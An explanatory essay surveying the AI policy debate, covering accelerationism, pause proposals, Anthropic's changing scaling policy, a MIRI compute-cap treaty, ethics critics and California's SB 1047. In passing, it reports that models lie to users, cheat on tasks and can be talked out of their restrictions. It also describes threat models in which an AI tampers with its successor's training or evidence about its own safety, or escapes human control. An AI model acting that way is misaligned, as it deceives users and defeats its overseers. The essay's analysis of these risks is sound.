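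Selection also reduces variance. After 25 generations, about 99 percent of the bacteria would be of the fitter kind, and mean fitness would almost stop rising. The market equivalent is a monopoly. Governments have sometimes restored variety by breaking one up, as the United States did with the telephone company AT&T in 1984, so some regulation increases variance.

Selection also works only if something survives the failures. When a start-up fails, its investors lose money, but its competitors survive and learn from the mistake. If one variant killed everyone, there would be no later generation in which better variants could spread. An e/acc supporter can answer that no AI system is dangerous enough for this to matter, but Fisher's theorem can't support that claim about AI.

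### The "will of the universe"

Verdon says e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe". One reader replied to his post with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because her body would return useful nutrients to the soil. Nobody would accept this as a reason to withhold treatment, even though the doctor is right about the nutrients.

David Hume argued in 1739 that statements about what is the case don't imply what anyone ought to do unless one adds a statement about what is good. Verdon leaves out that statement, which would be something like "the more energy a civilisation uses, the better". People can accept or reject it without knowing any physics.

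Some defenders of e/acc answer that values evolve too, so the values that last will be the ones that favour growth. Perhaps they will, but that wouldn't show that those values are right. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, went from several thousand members in the nineteenth century to a handful today. Celibacy made the sect hard to sustain, but that doesn't mean celibacy is wrong.

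E/acc's appeal to physics also gives people little reason to act. If physics guarantees a future of greater intelligence, the movement isn't needed to bring it about. If the outcome depends on what people do, they still have to decide whether they want it.

Verdon is indifferent to biology. He expects minds to leave biological bodies to spread to the stars, and he compares attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. Some people fear that unconscious machines might replace us. Verdon replies that conscious minds would outcompete such "zombie" minds, but he gives no evidence for this. Bacteria, which few people think are conscious, outweigh all animals about 35 times over, so a lack of consciousness is no obvious handicap in evolution.

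He also argues that humans would not exist if earlier species had feared what might branch off from them. Humans can be glad those species could not prevent this, but the argument does not reassure a species about to be replaced. Neanderthals, for example, disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans' spread across Europe.

Andreessen differs from Verdon here. He borrows Land's term "techno-capital machine" but insists that the machine "works for us". He believes people will always be in charge of their technology, so he doesn't need to consider whether losing control would matter.

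### What planners can know

One part of Verdon's argument doesn't depend on thermodynamics. He writes that officials work from simple models of a complicated society, and that information reaches them late and loses detail on the way up. Even if they could watch everyone all the time, they could act only on what people can understand and put into words, which leaves out much of what is happening. If the officials at the top are corrupt, their errors affect everybody.

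Andreessen makes a shorter version of the argument, using Hayek's point that knowledge is scattered. He writes that "all actual information is on the edges," with the people closest to the buyer.

The EU's AI Act offers some support for the accelerationist argument that lawmakers struggle to predict how a technology will develop. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use and included no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared the next year, and legislators had to add a set of rules for the models behind it and similar products.

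The argument is much stronger against rules that tell companies how to do things than against rules that limit a harm and let companies choose the method. In 1990 Congress capped the sulphur dioxide that American power stations could emit and let them trade permits, so officials didn't need to know whether a given plant should install a filter or buy cleaner coal. Emissions fell, and the program cost less than the government had forecast. Hayek himself wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours were compatible with competition.

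The scattered knowledge in Hayek's argument is knowledge that buyers and sellers have reason to act on. A software company knows what its customers will pay, but it has less reason to find out whether its product helps a stranger break into a hospital's computers, since neither it nor its customers would bear the loss. And if society is too chaotic for officials to predict the effects of a rule, it is also too chaotic for a company to predict the effects of a new kind of mind. This shared ignorance favours small, reversible steps, and releasing a model that anyone can download is hard to reverse.

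### Andreessen's two essays

Andreessen (2023) published the first of his essays on AI, *Why AI Will Save the World*, in June 2023. According to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, Andreessen felt he had to write it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. He promises a patient AI tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist, faster growth, and fewer deaths in war because commanders will get better advice. He then goes through five fears about AI.

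Andreessen first addresses the fear that AI will kill everyone. He calls this a "category error", because AI is code that people own and control, has no goals, and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". But a chess program isn't alive either, and it can still beat its programmers. An AI system can be dangerous without being alive if it acts as though it had goals its owners did not intend. In his annotations to the essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs writes that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when praising it and as mere code when defending it.

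Andreessen's better question is what evidence would prove the fear of extinction wrong. In 2023, few of the people who warned of extinction had said what evidence would reassure them. Andreessen likewise did not say what would disprove his own claim that AI will not destroy the world.

Andreessen answers the second fear, that AI will ruin society with hate speech and misinformation, by arguing that efforts to restrict such output always grow into censorship. On the third, job loss, he argues that lower prices leave customers with money to spend on other things, which creates new work. He answers the fear of inequality by saying that the owners of a technology get richest by selling it to everyone. He accepts only the fifth fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things, but says that most of those things are already crimes and that the police and the army can use AI too. He adds that China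 might win the AI race, which he considers a danger.

Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed in October 2023 and covers all technology. He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that the first two are running out. He therefore believes in accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". His list of enemies includes "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and above all the precautionary principle.

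In his most notorious passage, Andreessen writes that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that failing to prevent a death that AI could have prevented "is a form of murder". Fortune (2023) asked who was calling for slower AI in medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives AI might end. 404 Media accused him of attacking a straw man. Both critics slightly underrate the passage, because a general pause would also delay medical uses, and the calculation in Bostrom's later paper shows that the deaths could be numerous. But if delaying AI counts as murder, so does releasing a system with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, which amounts to hundreds of millions of expected deaths.

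Some of Marc Andreessen's goals are physically implausible. He wants everyone to use as much energy as people in rich countries do, and then 1,000 times more. Americans use energy at an average rate of about 9 kilowatts each. If 8.2 billion people each used 1,000 times as much, the total would be about 74,000 terawatts, and nearly all of it would end up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so this would add about 60 percent to the heat it takes in, however clean the power stations were. Most of that energy would have to be used away from Earth. Andreessen does expect people to settle other planets, but he also presents nuclear fission as a solution available today.

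### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen explains support for AI regulation with a theory that the economist Bruce Yandle put forward in 1983. Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally, supported them because they didn't want competition from legal shops. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely fear an AI disaster, while the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and free software. He thinks the bootleggers always win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to tame the banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks then grew much larger.

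This argument has considerable merit. Three weeks before the essay appeared, Sam Altman had told the Senate that the government should license the most capable AI models. Licensing by an existing industry's regulator has a poor record. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states from 1938 to 1978, and it approved no new major airline in that time. Fares fell after Congress ended its power. Fixed costs can also keep out new companies, even without licensing. A law requiring tests that cost $5 million per model would add 5 percent to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train, and double the cost of one that took $5 million.

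But the theory is about who gains from a rule, not whether the rule is needed, as Andreessen partly concedes when he writes that bootleggers win even when the Baptists are right. He also applies it to only one side. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies, and Jacobs complains that he never examines his own motives. A company can be a bootlegger for weak rules as easily as for strict ones. In June 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften the AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation.

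Capture can therefore leave the public with too little regulation as well as too much. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the safety checking on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress opened the market to new airlines and abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, but it kept the FAA and its safety inspections. For AI, legislators could exempt small developers, as Biden's computing threshold did, and give the tests to inspectors whom the companies neither choose nor pay. This would reduce the danger of capture, though large companies would still have more lawyers to influence the tests.

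### The inevitability argument

Even a well-designed rule is pointless if AI will arrive on the same schedule anyway. Andreessen says that only a totalitarian world government could stop AI because, unlike plutonium, it is made of "math and code".

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil made a more careful case in their 2025 essay "The future of AI is already written". They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. They argue that people discover technologies in an order that nobody chooses and that depends on what is already known and what is useful. They point out that inventors have often made the same discovery independently at about the same time, and that societies with no contact developed similar things. When the Spanish reached Mexico, they found cities, markets, writing and tax collectors. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil conclude that full automation will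 come because it will be so valuable, and that nobody can limit AI to assisting workers, since AI that replaces them will be more competitive. In their view, people can only decide whether to bring about full automation themselves or leave that to others.

Opponents cite technologies that people have held back. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no wave of gene-edited children followed. Andreessen unintentionally gives another example in his manifesto, where he laments that the United States never built the 1,000 nuclear power stations that Richard Nixon wanted by 2000. The country has 94 operating reactors. If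 he is right that the stations would have been hugely valuable, their absence shows that a society can forgo such a technology for half a century.

These cases are weaker precedents for controlling AI than they seem. The nuclear powers kept their own weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons but secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. Few companies would have profited from gene-edited babies, whereas many expect to profit from AI, which also offers military advantages. However, besides mathematics, the most advanced AI needs very large data centres and chips that only a few factories can make, using lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. These requirements make it easier to control than Andreessen suggests, at least until cheaper hardware and better methods let smaller developers build equally capable systems.

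Restraint would probably delay advanced AI more easily than prevent it. But most people who want caution are asking for a delay, and in Bostrom's model even a few years can be worth having. Simultaneous discovery shows that several people were close to the same invention at the same time, but governments or companies might still have been able to shift that time by ten years. If people can influence when advanced AI arrives, the claim that it will happen anyway is not a reason to make it happen sooner.

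### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version of accelerationism that takes the dangers of AI seriously. In his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", he agrees with Andreessen that technology has done immense good and that delaying it does harm. But he thinks AI is different from earlier inventions because it could become a new kind of mind that overtakes ours. He is equally worried that a government or a company could use fear of AI to take control of it.

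He calls his alternative d/acc, where the d stands for "defensive", "decentralised" and "democratic". He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, software whose correctness a computer can prove, and tools that let ordinary users check false claims online. The idea is related to Bostrom's differential technological development, but adds the condition that the defences should not depend on a central authority.

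Buterin's approach would sometimes mean giving defenders a head start with new AI systems. Suppose a program has 1,000 security flaws and a new AI system can find all of them. If attackers and defenders get the system on the same day, attackers need only one flaw that the defenders haven't yet repaired. If defenders get it three months earlier, they may have repaired nearly all the flaws by the time attackers get it. Andreessen also wants to use AI for defence, but he presents this as a reason not to restrict AI at all.

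Markets won't necessarily supply the defences. An air filter in a school protects pupils' families too, who pay nothing for it, so schools buy fewer filters than would be good for everyone. Many tools are also useful to both attackers and defenders. For example, attackers could steal a system that finds flaws for defenders and use it as a weapon. Decentralisation makes this worse, because attackers can get any tool that is available to everyone.

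Buterin came to think that d/acc might not be enough. In January 2025 he suggested making people legally liable for harm their AI systems cause. If that proved too weak, he wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. He proposed chips that would stop working unless several independent bodies regularly approved their use. The accelerationist label had stretched to include someone who wanted the ability to slow AI development. In earlier informal polls on Twitter, he had found that most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting a single group monopolise it, though his followers are not representative of the public.

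### What became of e/acc

While the tech right absorbed much of e/acc's outlook, Extropic went on developing chips that compute with random bits. In January 2026 Andreessen's firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast episode about his essay. In another interview, summarised on the firm's website, he says many of the biggest barriers to progress are regulation, policy choices and infrastructure. By then he was also spending heavily on politics.

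Marc Andreessen's shift from free markets to nationalism began in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", which asked the government, business and scientists to work "in concert" to make American AI dominant. A plan that large conflicts with his Hayekian argument that planners know too little to plan.

The New Atlantis reported that e/acc supporters who answered an informal Twitter poll in 2023 split about evenly between left and right. Verdon spoke that year as if the culture war between the two sides were over. In November 2026 he wrote that the Democratic Party was allying with "Islamo-Communists" to destroy the United States.

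## The case for pausing and its critics, since 2023

Buterin wanted the world to be able to cut its computing power in an emergency. Many people on the cautious side think developers should stop before there is an emergency, or at least promise in advance when they will. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers are learning to make AI systems more capable faster than they are learning to make them pursue what people intend.
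2. A company or country that slows down alone to close this gap falls behind the others, so competition punishes the careful.
3. If people lost control of a system much more capable than themselves, they might never get it back.
4. Developers should therefore hold back together, before anyone builds such a system, until they know how to control it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, present MIRI's evidence that AI capabilities are advancing faster than alignment. A model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can read a model's goals from those numbers or edit them to give it a new goal. Companies have not fully succeeded in stopping models from lying to users or cheating on tasks,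 or in stopping users from talking models out of their restrictions. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers who can't solve these problems will solve harder ones in time. These failures show that control is incomplete, but not that it is falling further behind capabilities.

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the effect of competition in 2016. In their model, teams that skimp on safety move faster, and the danger grows with the number of teams and with how much they know about one another's progress.

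How likely a disaster is remains a matter of judgement. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI outperformed people at every task. The median answer was 5 percent. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent risk is hundreds of times higher than societies accept from nuclear power. But engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, while the researchers in the survey had no comparable data.

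The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that people can learn to control such a system without having one to study. Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest once the system exists, so he would pause late. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, so a developer who plans to stop at the last moment may stop too late. If that happened, governments would have to police everyone's use of the model as well as the training of new ones.

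### Promises by single companies

The mildest proposals leave each company to pause its own work. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that later adopted similar ones. Anthropic defined danger levels by what a model could do and listed the safeguards each level required. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would stop developing and releasing it. Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself. A footnote let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones.

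In May 2025 Anthropic decided it could no longer show that its newest model would give little help to a novice making a chemical or biological weapon, so it added stronger filters and better protection against theft of the model. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, thinks the company would not have built such strong filters without the policy. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes that nine months and one large laboratory trial later, Anthropic still couldn't show that the danger was high. He calls this the "grey zone". A company that stopped work in that zone would have little evidence to persuade others to stop.

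Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) cited the grey zone, and said that politicians had turned against regulation and that no company could build some of the stronger safeguards alone. RAND, a research institute, considers it "currently not possible" to protect a model from the most capable state hackers. Williams and Freund point to another problem with the old policy, which made crossing a danger level so expensive that Anthropic had a reason not to admit it had done so.

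The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it clearly leads, it will delay them only while the lead lasts. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similar model has contained the risk of catastrophe, it will match their precautions before going on. Neither describes the present race, because no company is far ahead and a single careless competitor would release Anthropic from having to match the rest. In other situations, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

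Both promises cover only models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than about five times the cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress in a way likely to speed it up further. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled within a year sounds close to the second condition, but Anthropic compares the pace with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, not with the year before. Anthropic has revised the definition three times, in February, April and July 2026, and decides for itself whether a model meets it.

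Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic think it broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They explain that under the old policy the company started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if others lagged, while it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if others do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic now also publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, but it writes these itself and outside experts review only some of them.

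The episode supports the claim that competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage, since Anthropic, the first company to make such a promise, concluded that it couldn't keep it and stay competitive. But the support is limited because that conclusion also suited Anthropic's business.

### The six-month letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) in March of that year, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories went further than any company had. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that the first 1,100 names included Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the head of Stability AI, which makes image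 generators. Nearly 32,000 people eventually signed.

The trigger would have been hard to apply because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training methods, and developers mostly find out how capable a model is after training it. The signatories wanted a "public and verifiable" pause but didn't say who would verify it or how. They wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, under outside audit, that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

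No leading company paused. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so a pause might not have changed its plans much, but its rivals were working hard to catch up with GPT-4. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. In *The Pause Letter*, the institute's own review a year later, Aguirre (2024) concluded that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

Governments did more. Biden signed his executive order on AI, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at a British summit, and the European Parliament passed the AI Act. Aguirre welcomes these steps without claiming that the letter caused them. The EU had proposed its law two years before the letter, and ChatGPT would have made politicians pay attention anyway. The letter's main effect was probably to make fear of AI respectable. Two months after it appeared, hundreds of experts, including Altman, signed a statement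 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

Yudkowsky did not sign the open letter calling for a six-month moratorium. He wrote in TIME that the moratorium would be better than nothing but that the letter was "asking for too little". He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

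### A ban on superintelligence

By October 2025 the Future of Life Institute was asking for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* makes lifting the ban conditional on "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and on "strong public buy-in". The second condition departs from the usual safety argument, because the public could refuse even a system that every scientist thought safe.

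Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry signed a call to ban AI superintelligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and the total later passed 134,000.

The statement is one sentence long, which made it easy to sign. It doesn't specify who would impose the ban, check compliance or decide that scientists had reached a consensus. It sets no numerical threshold, so a company could train ever more capable models and claim that each one was not yet superintelligence. Bannon and Hinton could both support it without agreeing on any particular law.

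### A halt by treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares made the strictest case for pausing in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training rewards behaviour and doesn't give a system the goal its developers had in mind. They compare this to evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. They are nearly certain that a superintelligence built with present methods would likewise want things nobody intended, need resources that people also need, and win any conflict over them. The comparison with evolution doesn't justify that much confidence, because developers try to examine their systems and correct them in advance, which evolution could not do.

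Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty that they argue would be worth signing even if the risk from AI were only 10 percent. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition and bring in other countries with security guarantees, access to computing and, if necessary, sanctions. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

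The treaty's limits depend on the amount of computation used in training. The coalition would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Biden's reporting threshold was 100 times higher than the ban's. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would ban training an equivalent model in the same way. People could keep using existing models.

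To check compliance, intelligence agencies and police would find the world's AI chips, and inspectors would watch how their owners used them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would take about a week to reach the monitored level and about two years to reach the banned level.

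Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research, though they admit this is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without approval. The restrictions would cover thousands or tens of thousands of people, and states would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars would stay legal.

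Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, coalition members could disrupt a country's work on superintelligence in other ways if sanctions failed to stop it. The halt might last decades. Before lifting it, leaders would look for years of proven success in alignment research, among other things. Scher and colleagues concede that governments are unwilling to sign such a treaty now, and they propose beginning with smaller steps that build trust.

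### What could go wrong with a pause

Bostrom worried that development might jump forward when a ban ended, and a simple calculation illustrates how large the jump could be. If developers used four times as much computation for their largest models each year, and better methods cut the amount needed to a third, each year's models would be effectively 12 times larger than the previous year's. If chip-making and research continued through a two-year ban on training, the first model afterwards could be effectively 144 times larger than the last one before it, and testers would have had no models in between to learn from. After a six-month pause like the one the 2023 letter proposed, the increase would be about 3.5-fold.

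The treaty's limits on research would remove most of this jump, but a factor of 16 from chips would remain if production kept pace. Chip buyers would probably order fewer if they couldn't train larger models. Scher and colleagues recognise that surviving chips would let a country that broke the treaty move quickly. If governments closed the factories and destroyed the chips, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but Scher and colleagues chose the milder version as more politically realistic. They also argue that waiting would make the problem worse, since chips and secret facilities will become more widespread.

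A pause can also help whoever ignores it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, China's best company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without wider enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years. Karnofsky opposes slowing down alone because it would help those who don't. Whether an agreement could hold depends on how dangerous governments think superintelligence is. Suppose a government values a world without superintelligence at 0, building it first and surviving at 10, and extinction at −100. If the risk of extinction is p, a government that builds it while its rival keeps the agreement can expect 10(1 − p) − 100p. This is better than the 0 it would get by keeping the agreement only if p is below about 9 percent.

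Below that level, each government would break the agreement even if it trusted the other to keep it. Above it, each would prefer to keep the agreement as long as the other did. But a government that suspected cheating might still race, because extinction would threaten it either way and it might at least win. Leaders therefore need to be able to check on one another as well as be persuaded that the risk is high.

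Checking compliance is harder than it was for nuclear weapons in one respect, because AI chips have many legal uses. A violator could reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations in six months with about 64 H100s, which are easy to hide. A run of 10²⁶ operations in the same time would take about 6,300 chips, worth around $200 million, and its electricity use alone might reveal it. The low limit so leaves room for some undetected cheating, as long as dangerous models still need large training runs. Scher and colleagues concede that this may be changing, since some recent models improve by doing more computation while answering a question. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq throughout the 1980s and missed a secret weapons programme, which is a reason to expect some failures even with inspectors on site.

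A halt would also give power to the people enforcing it. Two governments would at first be the treaty's only decision-makers, with authority to inspect data centres and question researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence. That answer fits awkwardly with MIRI's wider view, because nobody could rule through a superintelligence that nobody can align. It is more convincing to people who think alignment may succeed, but they have less reason to want a halt. A freeze would also protect companies that already own models above the limit, because they could keep selling them while newcomers would find it very hard to train anything as good.

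### The ethics critics

Another group thought the debate over the pause focused on the wrong dangers. The letter's first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell warned that language models stitch together patterns, including prejudices, from collections of text too large for anyone to check. Within days of the letter, the four published a reply arguing that the harms of AI come from what people and companies are doing now, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They called for laws that would make companies disclose how they build their systems and answer for the results. They also argued that talk of powerful "digital minds" advertises the products and shifts responsibility from the makers to the machines.

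Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* linked the letter to longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is a top moral priority. In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres placed longtermism in a larger family of beliefs they called TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (Maréchal 2026, *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*). Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that accelerationists and safety advocates both inherited the goal of a utopia built by superhuman machines. They also argue, on engineering grounds, that nobody can show that a machine meant to do anything is safe, because testers need a defined purpose to check a system against.

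Their history fits some of the people involved, such as More, who led the Extropians, and Yudkowsky, who when young wanted the singularity as soon as possible. It is a much worse fit for Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists to warn of extinction. A belief's origins also don't show whether it is true. Maréchal, who calls the belief system a cult, gives a better reason to study it, which is that its adherents now direct trillions of dollars of investment.

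Other critics focus on who gains from talk of catastrophe. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that such talk lets AI's builders present themselves as humanity's indispensable guardians while warehouse workers labour under algorithmic surveillance. Soon after Andreessen's manifesto, Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* made a similar complaint about effective altruists and effective accelerationists, arguing that their shared assumption that general AI is close draws attention away from hidden labour, biased algorithms and the rights of artists.

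O'Sullivan's suspicion is reasonable when Altman or Musk warn about the dangers of AI while building it, but it is hard to apply to MIRI, whose proposed treaty would forbid the companies' next products. His strongest evidence is that Biden's order put its firmest duties on large future models and Britain's AI safety body concentrated on extreme risks, while the rules on workplace surveillance stayed the same. The EU's AI Act is a counterexample, since its original draft dealt mainly with present uses such as hiring and policing.

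In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophic risk distracts the public from AI's present harms, in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read headlines about catastrophic risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. The experiments measured the public's worries, however, and officials' time and research budgets may be more limited than people's capacity to worry.

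Safety researchers complain in return that demands for justice or inclusion can be too general for an engineer to build into a model, which Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the scoping argument. To measure the gap between safety and ethics research, they sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by vocabulary and mapped who wrote with whom. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the fields. The fields may be less separate than those numbers suggest, because half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both. Such a sorting also counts people who make image classifiers harder to fool as safety researchers, whether or not they are concerned with extinction risk.

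Roytburg and Miller want the two sides to share research programmes, and suggest starting with systems that nobody can read. These are a problem both for ethics researchers who want companies to explain automated decisions and for safety researchers who examine the inside of models. The two sides' policies also overlap. The 2023 letter asked for outside audits, liability for harm and labels on synthetic media, which ethics critics could support. Aguirre wants developers to build narrow, controllable tools, much as Gebru and Torres do. Oldenburg and Papyshev also see a risk on the critics' side, because some critics regard the harms as so deeply rooted that regulation can do little about them.

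### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the choice between racing and halting, but they do so because they expect AI to change the world slowly. In "AI as Normal Technology" they distinguish inventing a method from building products with it and reorganising work around those products. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs. They expect AI to spread about as slowly, especially in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous.

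They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. A company can limit a system's permissions, record its actions, require human approval and install an automatic cut-off, and none of these measures depends on the system having good goals. They are sceptical of relying on the model to prevent misuse, because it often can't tell whether the email it is writing is an advertisement or a fraud. Spam filters and banks' checks are better placed to catch fraud.

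Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover, to limits on who may build AI. They want governments to collect reports of accidents, protect whistleblowers and help defenders. They argue that restrictions would fail as knowledge spread, and would leave society dependent on a few providers whose flaws would affect everyone. Because experts disagree so much about the risks, the two favour measures that are useful whoever turns out to be right.

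Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks may always take far fewer resources than defending against them. The maker of a new virus, for example, needs to succeed only once, while everyone else needs protection. They share Buterin's worry that attackers may have the advantage at first even where defenders eventually win. Slow adoption is least likely inside AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as it is ready. Anthropic's danger levels include a model that does much of a company's research, because it could interfere with the training of its successor or with the evidence about its own safety. Competition may also push companies to loosen the permissions that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

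In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of shared views with several of the forecasters behind "AI 2027", a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for an intelligence explosion that a company keeps secret. They also agreed that a general AI able to do nearly everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, but they still disagreed about whether it would arrive soon.

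## Regulation and the race with China, 2024 to 2026

The first big legislative contest over AI was in California, home to most of the leading American AI companies. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have made the companies' voluntary safety promises legally binding.

### SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Probably no model had passed that mark when the legislature voted. A developer would have had to protect such a model from theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have banned the release of any model with an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling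 a critical harm.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and that developers would have had to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases. The state would have had a strong case if a company's own tests showed that its model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the company released it without filters, and someone used it that way. The case would have been weak if the company had installed the best filters available and a skilled attacker got past them.

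Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. Anthropic gave qualified support after Wiener amended it. In a letter quoted in West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024), the company said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks but called parts of it "concerning or ambiguous". OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it. OpenAI thought Congress should make such rules. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who led the ImageNet project, argued that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with models that anyone can download and alter.

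According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers would have to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. This addressed half of the complaint, but the ban on risky releases also covered altered copies, so Meta would have had to judge what other people might turn a model into before publishing it. Supporters could say that this was the ban's purpose, since nobody can recall a published model.

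Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he also objected that the bill ignored whether a system would be used in a high-risk setting.

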